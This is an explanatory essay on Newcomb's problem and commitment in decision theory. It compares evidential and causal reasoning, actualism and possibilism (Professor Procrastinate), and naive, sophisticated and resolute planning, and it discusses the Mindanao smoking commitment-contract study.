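# Intentions, Predictors and the Power to Defect: Commitment in Newcomb-Style Decisions

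## What is the problem about plans, predictors and the power to defect?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in the theory of rational choice. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever is inside. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and the predictor's record but not its forecast, and nothing she does now will change what the opaque box contains.

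William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, crediting Newcomb. It reached a wider public through Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave most of the column to Nozick, who had read more than 650 pages of readers' letters. To stop agents from evading prediction, Nozick's rules there say that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose by some random event, such as a coin toss.

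Some familiar situations have the structure of Newcomb's problem. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Both do better if they work both fields together. But once the first farmer's harvest is in, he has no selfish reason to help with the second, and his neighbour, expecting this, doesn't help him. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, treats this as a Newcomb problem in which one party predicts whether another will later make a sacrifice, and gives or withholds a large benefit accordingly. Defecting in such cases means departing from a plan or a cooperative act when doing so is to one's advantage at that moment. In Newcomb's problem, the agent defects by taking both boxes. The farmer's case differs in that, when he decides, he already knows whether his neighbour has helped him. Greene calls cases of that kind "open" and the standard version, in which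 the box is still shut, "closed".

### Two arguments and a sum

There are four combinations of forecast and choice.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes compares the choices in two possible cases, one of which already holds. If the million is there, taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 and taking one box gives $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both boxes gives $1,000 and taking one box gives nothing. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead in each case, so decision theorists say that it dominates.

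The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. If she takes one box, she gets the million with probability p, so one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000p. If she takes both, she gets $1,000 for certain, plus the million if the predictor is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. Two-boxing then has an expected value of $1,000,000(1 − p) + $1,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005.

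Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work through the case of a predictor that is right nine times in ten. One-boxing then has an expected value of $900,000, against $101,000 for two-boxing. At 99% accuracy, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. The threshold is so close to 50% only because the visible prize is so small beside the hidden one. If the transparent box held $500,000, p would have to exceed 0.75 for one-boxing to have the higher expected value. So the one-boxer's case does not depend on a godlike predictor, although most versions of the story include one.

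The calculation treats each extra dollar as equally valuable, and the threshold changes for someone who does not value money that way. One of Gardner's correspondents, the political scientist William Riker, suspected that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how they value money. Nozick disagreed. Two people can agree about every ordinary lottery over these amounts, which is how one would measure a difference in how they value money, and still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

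### Why causal decision theorists reject the sum

The disagreement is over the weights in the sum above. The chance of a full box is p when the agent considers one act and 1 − p when she considers the other, although it is the same box and the predictor filled it or left it empty long before.

On evidential decision theory, an agent should weigh an act by how good the world is likely to be given that she does it, and pick the act that would be the best news. On causal decision theory, she should weigh it by what it would bring about. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, writes both as weighted sums, in which the agent multiplies the desirability of each possible outcome z by a probability and adds up the results. For the evidential theorist, the probability is Cr(z | o), the agent's confidence in z given that she takes option o. For the causal theorist, it is her confidence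 that z would result if she were to take o.

The two agree in most decisions, but not in this one. Let q be the agent's confidence that the million is already in the box. Her choice has no effect on whether it is there, so q is the same whichever option she considers. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of q, and raising the predictor's accuracy from 60% to 99% doesn't reduce that difference.

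Why use q rather than p, when reasoning by dominance can go badly wrong? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He ignores that studying raises his chance of passing. One might conclude that dominance reasoning is safe only when the acts and the states of the world are probabilistically independent, and in Newcomb's problem they plainly are not.

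Nozick considered that rule and rejected it. In the case he gave Gardner's readers, a man knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and if S is the father, the man has the gene and will die of it too. The same gene carries a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer the academic life whether or not he is to die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should play baseball because choosing it would be evidence that T is his father. The choice changes what the man should believe about his parentage, but not who his father is. So dominance fails for the student, whose act influences the result, but holds for the son, whose act is only a symptom. Causal decision theorists think Newcomb's agent is in the same position as the son.

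That is a good argument against always acting on correlations, but it is less clear whether it settles Newcomb's problem. Nozick himself thought that anyone who offers a clear parallel case must also explain why the original seemed unclear, and that this explanation must not be a reason to decide the two cases differently. He made the same demand of readers on the other side, one of whom had written that the situation was equivalent to choosing first, in the open, with the predictor responding afterwards.

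One-boxers also have a blunter argument, known as "Why ain'cha rich?". People who take one box leave with close to a million dollars on average and people who take both leave with far less, so one-boxers ask what good the two-boxers' rationality does them. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about having a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose. The table makes his reply easier to see, since the agent chooses only the row and not the column. If the box is empty, her options are $0 and $1,000, and a two-boxer takes the better one. If it is full, her options are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and a one-boxer takes the worse one. On this view, comparing average winnings means comparing people who had different options.

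People still disagree about the problem. Of the first 148 letters that took it up in 1973, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both; the rest proposed cheating or denied that the situation was possible. Professional philosophers lean the other way. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 show that 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% towards one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer. These percentages cover 1,071 respondents; another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. A forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks the answers down by field and shows a much wider gap among the 48 decision theorists, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one. But 48 is a small group, and people who already accept causal decision theory may be more likely to work in the field.

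### What the agent brings to the choice

Both arguments treat the choice as a single moment, but the predictor presumably based its forecast on something in the agent's past. It could have used any of several things, and much of the dispute about commitment depends on distinguishing between them.

An intention is a settled attitude towards a future act. It normally leads to the act, but the agent can give it up. Someone who intends on Monday to take one box on Friday can still take both when Friday comes. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates this attitude by offering a prize for intending to drink something unpleasant rather than for drinking it. A plan is a structure of such intentions that covers several steps and often contains conditions, such as "If the driver takes me home, I will pay her when we arrive."

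A disposition is a standing tendency to choose a certain way in a certain kind of situation. An agent can have one without ever having thought about the situation, and she can sometimes cultivate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before any predictor appears, but the act of one-boxing, which the agent still chooses freely, remains irrational.

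A policy is a rule, judged as a whole, for what to do in each situation the agent might face. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use a causal diagram to show how a policy differs from a single decision. One arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to her decision, and a separate path runs from the rule to the forecast. No arrow runs from the decision to the forecast. Changing the rule would therefore change both the decision and the forecast, while changing only the decision would not affect the forecast. As a result, the questions "what is the best rule to have?" and "what is the best thing to do now?" can have different answers even when the diagram is the same.

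To bind oneself, by contrast, is to remove or penalise a later option, so that the later self no longer decides freely. Suppose that before the forecast the agent signs an enforceable contract to forfeit $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The bottom row of the table becomes $999,000 and −$1,000, and one-boxing now pays more in both columns. No causal decision theorist would object to taking one box on those terms. But as Greene points out, an agent who can bind herself in such ways faces a different decision problem. She has lost her power to defect, or it has become too expensive to use, whereas the original puzzle is about an agent who keeps that power.

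### Can she, will she, and may she plan on it?

The cell at the lower left of the table is the best result on offer, $1,001,000. It belongs to the agent who gets the reward for being expected to take one box and then takes both. People ask three different questions about that cell and tend to run them together:

- Can the agent defect?
- Will she defect?
- May she rationally plan to have the predictor expect loyalty, and then defect?

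Some invented numbers help to separate the first two. Let 1,000 people play, 900 of whom take one box and 100 of whom take both, and let the predictor be right about 99% of each group. It fills the opaque box for 891 of the one-boxers and, by mistake, for one of the two-boxers. So 892 people make their choice with a million dollars in the opaque box. On the ordinary understanding of "can", all 892 can take both boxes: the second box is within reach, and no contract or mechanism stands in the way. One of them does. The table has a lower-left cell because of what these people are able to do, and the cell is nearly empty because of what they are like. (Whether "can" survives when the predictor is never wrong is a further dispute.)

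A lone winner matters in arguments about who chose well. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe, a two-boxer who won only the small prize, insists that she was unlucky and points to Chris, another two-boxer, who won both. Erica replies that one should look at the average winnings, over many plays, of people who choose a certain way. Chris's case shows that a two-boxer can win both prizes, but it is poor evidence that anyone could have set out to do so.

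Some of Gardner's readers wrote that if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, they would do their best to decide on one box so that the predictor would detect this. Some of them hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor. It forecasts the final choice, and a hope of switching is one more fact about the agent that bears on that choice. The predictor might miss this fact, but an agent who carries out the plan is still a two-boxer. Unless her kind of two-boxing is unusually hard to foresee, her prospects are the same as any other two-boxer's. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she has a 1% chance of getting the million, and her expected payoff is $11,000.

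Most defenders of two-boxing are not trying to outwit the predictor, and Nozick corrected the many readers who took the dominance argument for a scheme to do so. Its proponent expects to find the opaque box empty and to leave with $1,000. She still thinks she should take both boxes, because that is the right choice whatever the opaque box contains. Someone can therefore hold that defecting is rational once the prediction has been made, and also that it would be foolish to plan on getting the box filled and then switching at the last minute.

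How foolish the scheme is depends on how likely the predictor is to miss the switch. Let r be the probability that it mistakes a would-be switcher for a one-boxer. The scheme then has an expected value of $(1,000,000r + 1,000). If the predictor correctly identifies 99% of honest one-boxers, honest one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000, so the scheme does better only if r is above 0.989. The agent would need grounds for thinking that the predictor, despite its accuracy with honest one-boxers, would almost always mistake her for one.

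## Does being able to defect mean that an agent should be expected to defect?

In the example with 1,000 players, almost everyone who could have defected did not. Yet people who argue about commitment often reason that because an agent is free to defect and would gain by defecting, we should expect her to defect. To judge that inference, we also need to know whether she would defect if she had a reason to, and what she will count as a reason when the time comes.

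### What a rational agent can do

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defines what a person can do as what she would do given a good enough reason. He returns to Hume's two farmers, but removes some of the reasons the first to harvest might have for returning his neighbour's help. This farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he need not worry about his reputation, and he is indifferent to his neighbour. Both know this, so he harvests alone and does worse than he might have.

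Gauthier rejects the defence that the man who harvested alone did as well as he could. According to this defence, someone who cared about the neighbours might have got the help, but he is not such a person, so harvesting alone is the best that a rational man in his position can do. Gauthier objects that this treats being rational as a limit on what is possible, like a weak back. A rational person uses her reasons to choose among her possible acts, so the acts she turns down must have been possible too. For Gauthier, an act is possible for her if she would, or at least might, perform it given sufficient reason to choose it. He adds "might" because people sometimes choose an act and then fail to carry it out, which doesn't show that it was impossible.

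The farmer passes this test, because he would be in his neighbour's field at dawn if she offered him enough money. The one-boxers pass it too, since they would presumably take both boxes if the second held a medicine they needed. A man fails it if he is so frightened of flying that nothing would get him onto a plane.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) reports a doubt about a related kind of test, based on what an agent would do if she wanted to. People have no direct control over their desires, so it is unclear why what they would do with different desires is relevant to what they can do now. This doubt applies less to Gauthier's version, because a bribe gives the farmer a new reason without giving him a new desire.

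So the neighbour cannot get from "he is free to stay at home" to "he will stay at home" without a further premise, namely that he will count only the consequences from that moment on as reasons. In the story both farmers accept that premise, and it does all the work. (Gauthier's aim in the article is to replace it.)

The irrationality of an act cannot make that act impossible, but it can make a different one impossible. If an agent can do one thing only by intending to do another later, or believing that she will, then she cannot do the first if she thinks the later act would be irrational and thinks of herself as rational. Gauthier's example is a sincere assurance. The farmer can say the words, and he can help with the second harvest, but he cannot sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help while believing that he will have sufficient reason not to. He is stopped by his expectation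 about himself, so a farmer who knows that he could stay at home, but fully expects to help, can still give the assurance sincerely.

Gauthier argues that people can and do give sincere assurances and later break them. But a person cannot choose both acts together, because choosing to give a sincere assurance requires intending to honour it.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers also debate cases in which an agent could follow through but won't. The standard example comes from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986), which adapts a case by Holly Smith. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. If he accepted, nothing would prevent him from writing the review, but he would keep putting it off and never write it. Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and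 accepting without writing it is worth 0, since then nobody reviews the book.

Actualists value an act by what would in fact happen if the agent did it. If the professor accepted, he would not write, so accepting is worth 0. Since declining is worth 5, he ought to decline. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action she could follow over the rest of her life. The professor's best course is worth 10 and begins with accepting, so he ought to accept.

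The two sides disagree about which courses of action the professor should compare when he decides what to do, but they need not disagree about what he can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of ability that Smith proposed. In the weaker sense, he can complete a course of action if he can take the first step, could take the second once he had taken the first, and so on to the end. In the stricter sense, he can do a later act only if wanting now to do it would lead him to do it. The professor can write the review in the weaker sense, but not in the stricter one if he would put it off whatever he wanted today.

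Writers on this subject usually assume a definite fact about what the agent would do. If there is only a probability p that the professor would write the review, an actualist who goes by expected value would value accepting at 10p, which exceeds the 5 for declining when p is above one half. By that rule, a professor who finishes six reviews in ten should accept the next one.

Possibilists object that actualists excuse people from duties because of their own faults. A diligent colleague would have a duty to accept, but the professor escapes that duty by being lazy. This looks worse when the stakes are higher. Suppose a murderer could kill nobody today or tomorrow, but will freely kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that, of the things he can do today, he ought to kill one person.

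Actualists object that possibilists tell the professor to accept even though accepting will lead to the worst result. Possibilists would say the same if the value of accepting and not writing fell from 0 to −1,000, because accepting and writing would still be worth 10. They reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and may also have a conditional obligation to decline given that he won't write. But he must either accept or decline, and if he takes his own record seriously, he will decline, as actualists recommend.

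Newcomb-style cases concern an agent's own interests, and the actualist's objection seems harder to resist there. In Christopher Woodard's example, a nervous flyer would be best off buying a plane ticket and boarding the plane, but if she buys the ticket, she won't board and will have wasted the fare. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman answers that, in prudence as in morals, what matters is what she controls, and she controls whether she boards. According to the encyclopedia, intuitions about such cases are mixed.

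Jackson and Pargetter's own actualism contains something of both views. They hold that the professor ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write. These duties seem to conflict, since he can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their reply that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that would no longer be true, and he would have had no duty to say no. A further passage, in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), separates how to value options from which set of options to compare. Declining comes out better when the options are just "accept" and "decline", but accepting and writing comes out best when they are whole courses of action.

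Jackson and Pargetter's view requires giving up a principle that most people would want to keep: if someone ought to do two things together, she ought to do each of them. Critics add that the professor may still not know which verdict to act on.

### Options the agent can secure now

Douglas Portmore's securitism is meant to hold fixed only the part of the agent's future that she cannot now control. It works in four steps.

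1. Take the agent at a given moment and consider the intentions she could form then, together with the beliefs and desires she could have.
2. Discard any combination that includes attitudes she ought not to have. Suppose that Doug, at two o'clock, could make sure of a healthy dinner only by coming to believe that his life depended on it. That belief would be irrational, so it does not count.
3. For each remaining combination, work out what she would go on to do. Portmore calls the resulting courses of action "scrupulously securable", and only these are options.
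4. Rank the complete courses. A single act is permissible if it belongs to one of the best.

The professor's case has two versions. In the first, he would put off the review whatever he intended today, so accepting and writing is not an option for him. He should decline, because 5 is better than 0. In the second, if he accepted, he would fail to write only because he accepted without intending to write. If he decided today to accept and write, he would write. Accepting and writing, which is worth 10, is therefore an option for him, and he ought to accept. A simple actualist would excuse him from accepting in this version too, because he would not in fact write if he accepted. Under securitism, a bad intention does not excuse an agent who could replace it now.

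Portmore (2014), in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Choice*, later based the whole account on attitudes, holding that an agent ought to do what she would do if she had the attitudes she is required to have.

On this view, a deep enough fault still excuses an agent, and critics have objected to this. Jacob Ross raises a stranger objection, in which Sally is a decent person whom kidnappers are going to corrupt. Nothing she could intend today would ensure that she kills nobody in five years, and the best she can secure is killing one person instead of two. When the day comes, though, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Securitism therefore implies that a course in which she kills one person is permissible today, but that in five years she will be obliged to kill nobody. Defenders can reply that, for present purposes, she has to take a future she cannot secure as given, as she would someone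 else's future.

Brian Hedden limits options more tightly, to the decisions that an agent can make now. He wants her options to depend only on her state of mind, since she can be wrong about whether her legs will work or her resolve will last. One of the professor's options is to decide to accept and write, and the professor should value it by its consequences. If he would procrastinate regardless, that decision is still an option but a bad one, worth 0. For Portmore, accepting and writing is then not an option. On both views, the professor should decline in this case and accept if his decision would last.

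The decisions have to be specific. If the second professor decided merely "to accept", he would be deciding to accept and not write, but that isn't a reason against deciding to accept and write.

Before the forecast, an agent might want the opaque box to be filled and then to take both boxes. In the weaker sense of ability she can do this, since she can form an intention to take one box and drop it later. But she cannot ensure this outcome by intending it, because a predictor that detects this intention leaves the opaque box empty. She could still get $1,001,000 by intending to take one box and then changing her mind, provided that the predictor read only her intention and did not foresee the change. She cannot adopt this as a plan, however, because by Gauthier's point about pairs she cannot intend to take one box while already expecting to take both.

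### Planning around one's own defection

Securitists and actualists both let an agent treat some of her own later failures as facts. This often seems sensible but sometimes seems outrageous. In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson try to explain the difference, starting from two cases by Stephen White. In one, a man who expects to be cruel to his mother if he phones her on Mother's Day sends her a card instead. In the other, Pierre knows he is bad at keeping secrets, so he reveals a friend's secret now, while he can gain from it. Only the card seems acceptable, although both men reason from their own expected weakness.

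Their explanation relies on Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between reasons and what she called "logoi" (singular "logos"). A reason points to a good or bad result, as when one shouldn't move a box because the shelf would fall. A logos restricts which acts can be considered at all. For example, a chess player can't castle when the rules forbid it, however much castling would improve her position. Promises and rights work the same way.

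Expected weakness affects an agent's reasons by making the good result less likely, and it can also add harms of its own. If the man is going to be cruel, he has less to gain from the call, and he would also hurt his mother. But Pierre's duty to his friend forbids him to reveal the secret, and that duty is just as strong even though he will probably fail in it later.

Before the professor accepts the review, he may count his record against accepting. Once he has accepted, he may not drop the review for a more interesting project that he is more likely to finish on the ground that he would probably never have written the review. Schwenkler and Bierson call this a moderate actualism. It has exceptions, since a logos need not exclude every consideration. For example, someone with a gambling addiction may break a promise to attend a party if it turns out to be in a casino and her family's savings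 are at risk.

Berislav Marušić holds the stricter view that when an action is up to an agent, she evades responsibility if she settles whether she will do it by looking at evidence about herself. Schwenkler and Bierson reply with the example of a woman who is offered a job as a firefighter. She knows that she is less brave than the next candidate and would be more likely to hold back in a fire. She would count this against anyone else who wanted the job, so it is hard to see why she should ignore it in her own case. This seems right, and it is a reason against any general ban on planning around one's own defection.

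Their positive account is less secure. It relies on intuitions about cases, and they acknowledge that they have not argued for Anscombe's distinction itself. It is also unclear how much the account helps an agent whose only rule is self-imposed. They discuss a former smoker who is about to meet an old smoking friend and thinks of bringing good cigarettes in case she gives in. They think this is confused if she quit by adopting a rule, but may be reasonable if she quit by weighing whether each cigarette was worth it. But they add that a self-imposed rule excludes such reasoning only while she remains committed to it. A Newcomb agent who has adopted a rule of taking one box can ask, once the prediction has been made, why she should stay committed to it.

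### Forecasting the choice one is making

Planning around a later choice is different from forecasting the choice one is making now. Isaac Levi holds that an agent cannot know what she will choose while she is still deliberating, because if she knew, she would have finished deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn goes further and holds that she should not assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, derives both claims from a rule against circular reasons. Under this rule, an agent's reasons for an act may refer to the act and its results, but not to her choosing it. He makes an exception for acts meant to show someone else what she has chosen. An estimate of how likely she is to choose the act refers to her choosing it, so it cannot be one of her reasons.

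Gaifman uses a story about a loan to show what goes wrong otherwise. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to return it with $500 interest. Eve values the possible results of lending at 13 if he keeps his promise, 7 if he returns only the loan, and −16 if she loses the money. Refusing is worth 0. Her probabilities for the three results are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so lending has an expected value of 8.9. Then she meets Cassandra, a fine judge of people, whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Cassandra also predicts that Eve will lend the money anyway.

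Eve mixes the two sets of probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 on Cassandra's, and the value of lending falls to −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra wrong about her and so reduce the weight Cassandra deserves. At a weight of 0.7, the value of lending is 0.36, and Eve should lend. But if she lends, Cassandra was right about her and deserves a weight above 0.8, so Eve should refuse. Gaifman's solution is that Eve must leave the prediction about herself out of her deliberation, though she can add it to Cassandra's record afterwards. Eve therefore keeps the weight at 0.8 and refuses.

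The rule covers only the choice at hand. Gaifman lets an agent refer freely to other people's choices and to her own past and future ones. So when the professor answers the invitation in March, he can estimate a one-in-ten chance that he will write the review in May, but when he is deciding in May whether to write it, he cannot use that estimate as a reason to go for a walk instead.

One might object that people do estimate their own pending decisions, such as whether they will accept a job. Gaifman replies that such a person has in effect handed the decision to a partner who acts on feeling, and is guessing what the partner will do. This reply fits someone waiting to see which way she leans, but it is less convincing for someone who is seriously weighing the offer and knows she has turned down every offer like it.

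In most decisions, an agent can ignore how likely she is to choose an act, because she works out its expected value from the probabilities of its results given that she does it. Newcomb's problem is harder. Suppose a player knows that 892 boxes in 1,000 are full and that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and she applies these figures to herself. If x is the probability that she takes one box, then 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.892, which gives x = 0.9, so she has unintentionally assigned a probability to her own choice.

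Gaifman rules out probabilistic links of this kind between a choice and any event that the agent thinks the choice has no bearing on. If she thinks her choice has no bearing on what is in the box, she must disregard the correlation and take both boxes. But Gaifman asks whether she can really think this given all the evidence, and he is not convinced by Lewis's reply to "Why ain'cha rich?" The predictor is not making the choice, so it can use the figure of 0.9 as it stands.

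## How should an agent plan when it could later abandon the plan?

Under Gaifman's rule, an agent may not use a forecast of the choice she is making now, but she may use forecasts of her later choices. Anyone who plans several steps ahead needs such forecasts, because she may no longer want to take the later steps when she reaches them. The standard example is Ulysses, who must sail past an island where the sirens sing so beautifully that no sailor who hears them ever leaves.

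Suppose that, before he sails, Ulysses values the possible outcomes like this:

- He stays ashore: 5.
- His crew ties him to the mast and the ship carries him past the island: 9. (He would get home, but with some discomfort and humiliation.)
- He sails free, hears the song and holds his course: 10.
- He sails free, hears the song and turns towards the sirens: 0.

If he sails free, he will have to choose again at the island, and he knows the song will make him prefer to turn. The numbers represent only his preferences in port.

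### Three ways to plan the voyage

A naive planner treats every path through the tree as open to him and sets out on the one he likes best. Naive Ulysses therefore sails free, expecting 10, and gets 0. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out, he ignores what he already knows about his future preferences. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, by contrast describes naive sailors who have never heard of the sirens, so they think they are choosing only between a short route and a long one.

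A sophisticated planner starts from the last choice and works backwards. He would turn at the island, so sailing free is worth 0 to him now. The rope is worth 9 and staying ashore is worth 5, so he takes the rope. If there is no rope, he stays ashore.

This assumes that he is certain to turn. Without the rope, his numbers are the same as Professor Procrastinate's, and he reasons as an actualist would, sailing free if he is more likely than not to hold his course. If he can have the rope, he sails free only when his probability of holding his course is above 0.9.

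In port, a resolute planner also picks the plan he likes best, but at the island he keeps to it because it is his plan. He sails free and gets 10.

| Planner | Expects | Gets | Gets if there is no rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Resolute | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The distinction between naive and sophisticated planning goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. His *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) examines people who abandon their plans merely because time has passed. Suppose someone can have $50 on day 10 or $100 on day 15, and values a reward by dividing it by one plus the number of days she must wait. On day 0, the $50 is worth about 4.5 to her and the $100 is worth 6.25, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 10, the $50 is worth 50 and the $100 only about 16.7, so she takes the $50. If each day of waiting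 reduced the value of a reward by the same percentage, the ratio between the two values would never change, and she would keep to her plan.

Strotz advised such a person to bind their later self if possible, and otherwise to look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", as sophisticated Ulysses does when he stays ashore. Hammond developed the idea in 1976 with the example of a potential addict who would like to try a drug and then stop, but knows that after trying it he won't want to stop. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made the voyage the best-known illustration. The philosopher Edward McClennen added the resolute planner in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

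### What the rope changes

Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, notes that the naive method would be correct if something forced the agent to fix her whole course of action at the start. It is naive because she usually has to choose only the first step then, and will choose the others later. Once the crew has tied Ulysses up, he can no longer choose to turn towards the sirens, so he doesn't have to forecast whether he would.

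A weaker kind of binding leaves the agent able to abandon the plan but penalizes her for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who joins a retirement scheme that charges a large penalty for early withdrawals. The penalty has to outweigh the temptation she will feel at the time. It may well deter someone who wants to spend her savings on a small luxury, but a fine would probably not stop a man under the sirens' spell.

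The rope stops Ulysses from acting on the preferences the song gives him. He protects his crew differently, by stopping their ears with wax. The sailors could still row to the island, but they never hear the song, so their preferences don't change.

Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, describes a standard picture in decision theory that treats a person as a series of short-lived agents with conflicting interests. On this picture, the present agent can control the later ones only by changing their incentives or their options. A resolution changes neither, so the picture leaves no room for it. If Ulysses merely resolves to sail past the Sirens, he still hears the song and can still turn toward it, with no added penalty.

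### A contract for smokers

If some people foresee that they will give in to temptation, they should be willing to pay to bind themselves. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested this with 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Staff from a local bank approached smokers in the street, surveyed them briefly, and randomly chose 781 to be offered a contract and 603 to be offered a card with an unpleasant picture of the harm smoking does. Everyone received leaflets on smoking, and the remaining 616 received nothing else.

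A smoker who signed the contract opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about one US dollar. For six months he could deposit money but not withdraw it, and for most people offered the contract, a collector would visit each week to pick up deposits. After that, he was due to take a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got his money back without interest. If he failed or didn't take the test, the bank gave all of it to charity. The average signer had about 550 pesos at stake by the end, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

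Of the 781 smokers, 83 (11%) signed. The main measure of success was a second test at twelve months, given with only a day or two of warning and with no money at stake. Smokers who received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between 9% and 15%. Both ranges reflect different ways of counting people who were missing or refused the test. The comparison includes everyone who received the offer, so it doesn't merely reflect the determination of those who signed. But the estimates are imprecise, with standard errors about half as large as the effects. The paper discloses that Karlan was president of a company offering commitment contracts online and that Zinman advised it.

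The contract seems to have helped some people quit smoking, but this is only indirect evidence that they planned in a sophisticated way. Before the offer, 66% of signers said they tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke, compared with 51% of those who declined. This suggests sophisticated planning, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for other characteristics. There is also evidence against it, because 74% of signers had said before hearing of the contract that they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. Someone who signs because she expects to fail without the contract should have been less confident.

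Only 29 of the 83 signers passed the six-month test, and the other 54 lost their deposits. A planner who could foresee her own choices would not normally sign up for a penalty too weak to stop her. Giné and colleagues suggest that signers may have been overconfident or only partly aware of their weakness, but they also allow that some knew the risk and thought a serious attempt was worth the money.

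The contract also bound signers less tightly than a rope would, since they could decide each week whether to put more money at risk. Those who failed had staked 277 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. Because people chose their own stakes, this doesn't show that larger stakes would have made those who failed quit. The trial also can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the collector's visits.

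Conclusions are even harder to draw from the 698 people who declined. Some may have wrongly thought they could quit unaided, and others may have distrusted the bank. Only 18% of all those who received the offer wanted to stop smoking straight away. A few may have relied on a resolution and kept it. By the twelfth month the signers also faced no external penalty, and 14 of the 29 who had passed at six months passed again. Resolve may explain this, but so may weaker cravings or a new habit.

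### Does the resolute planner do better?

With the rope, Ulysses gets 9 instead of the 10 he would have had by sailing free and holding his course. Without it, he stays ashore and does worse still. McClennen counts these losses against sophisticated choice. The sophisticated and the resolute planner have the same values in port and face the same voyage, but the resolute one gets more of what they both wanted. So, by the standards the sophisticated planner applies in port, he would do better to be resolute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and Gauthier both conclude that being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, which sometimes requires keeping to a plan even when another act would serve those concerns better.

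McClennen mainly had in mind agents whose way of evaluating options conflicts with expected utility theory, rather than Ulysses, and the chapter *Connections* in the same book (McClennen 1990) describes resolute choice as the solution to a problem these agents face. A staged version of the economist Maurice Allais's paradox shows the problem. A woman has a 34% chance of being allowed to choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34. If she isn't allowed to choose, she gets nothing.

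Before the draw, planning to gamble gives her a 33% chance of $2,500, and planning to take the certain money gives her a 34% chance of $2,400. She may prefer to plan on gambling, since the chances are nearly equal and the prize is larger. But if the draw gives her the choice, she may prefer the certain $2,400 to a gamble that could leave her with nothing. Her tastes would not have changed, and she would have learned only that she was lucky in the draw.

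If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will take the certain money, so she might pay someone a few dollars before the draw to force her to gamble. If she is resolute, she plans to gamble and does so without paying anyone.

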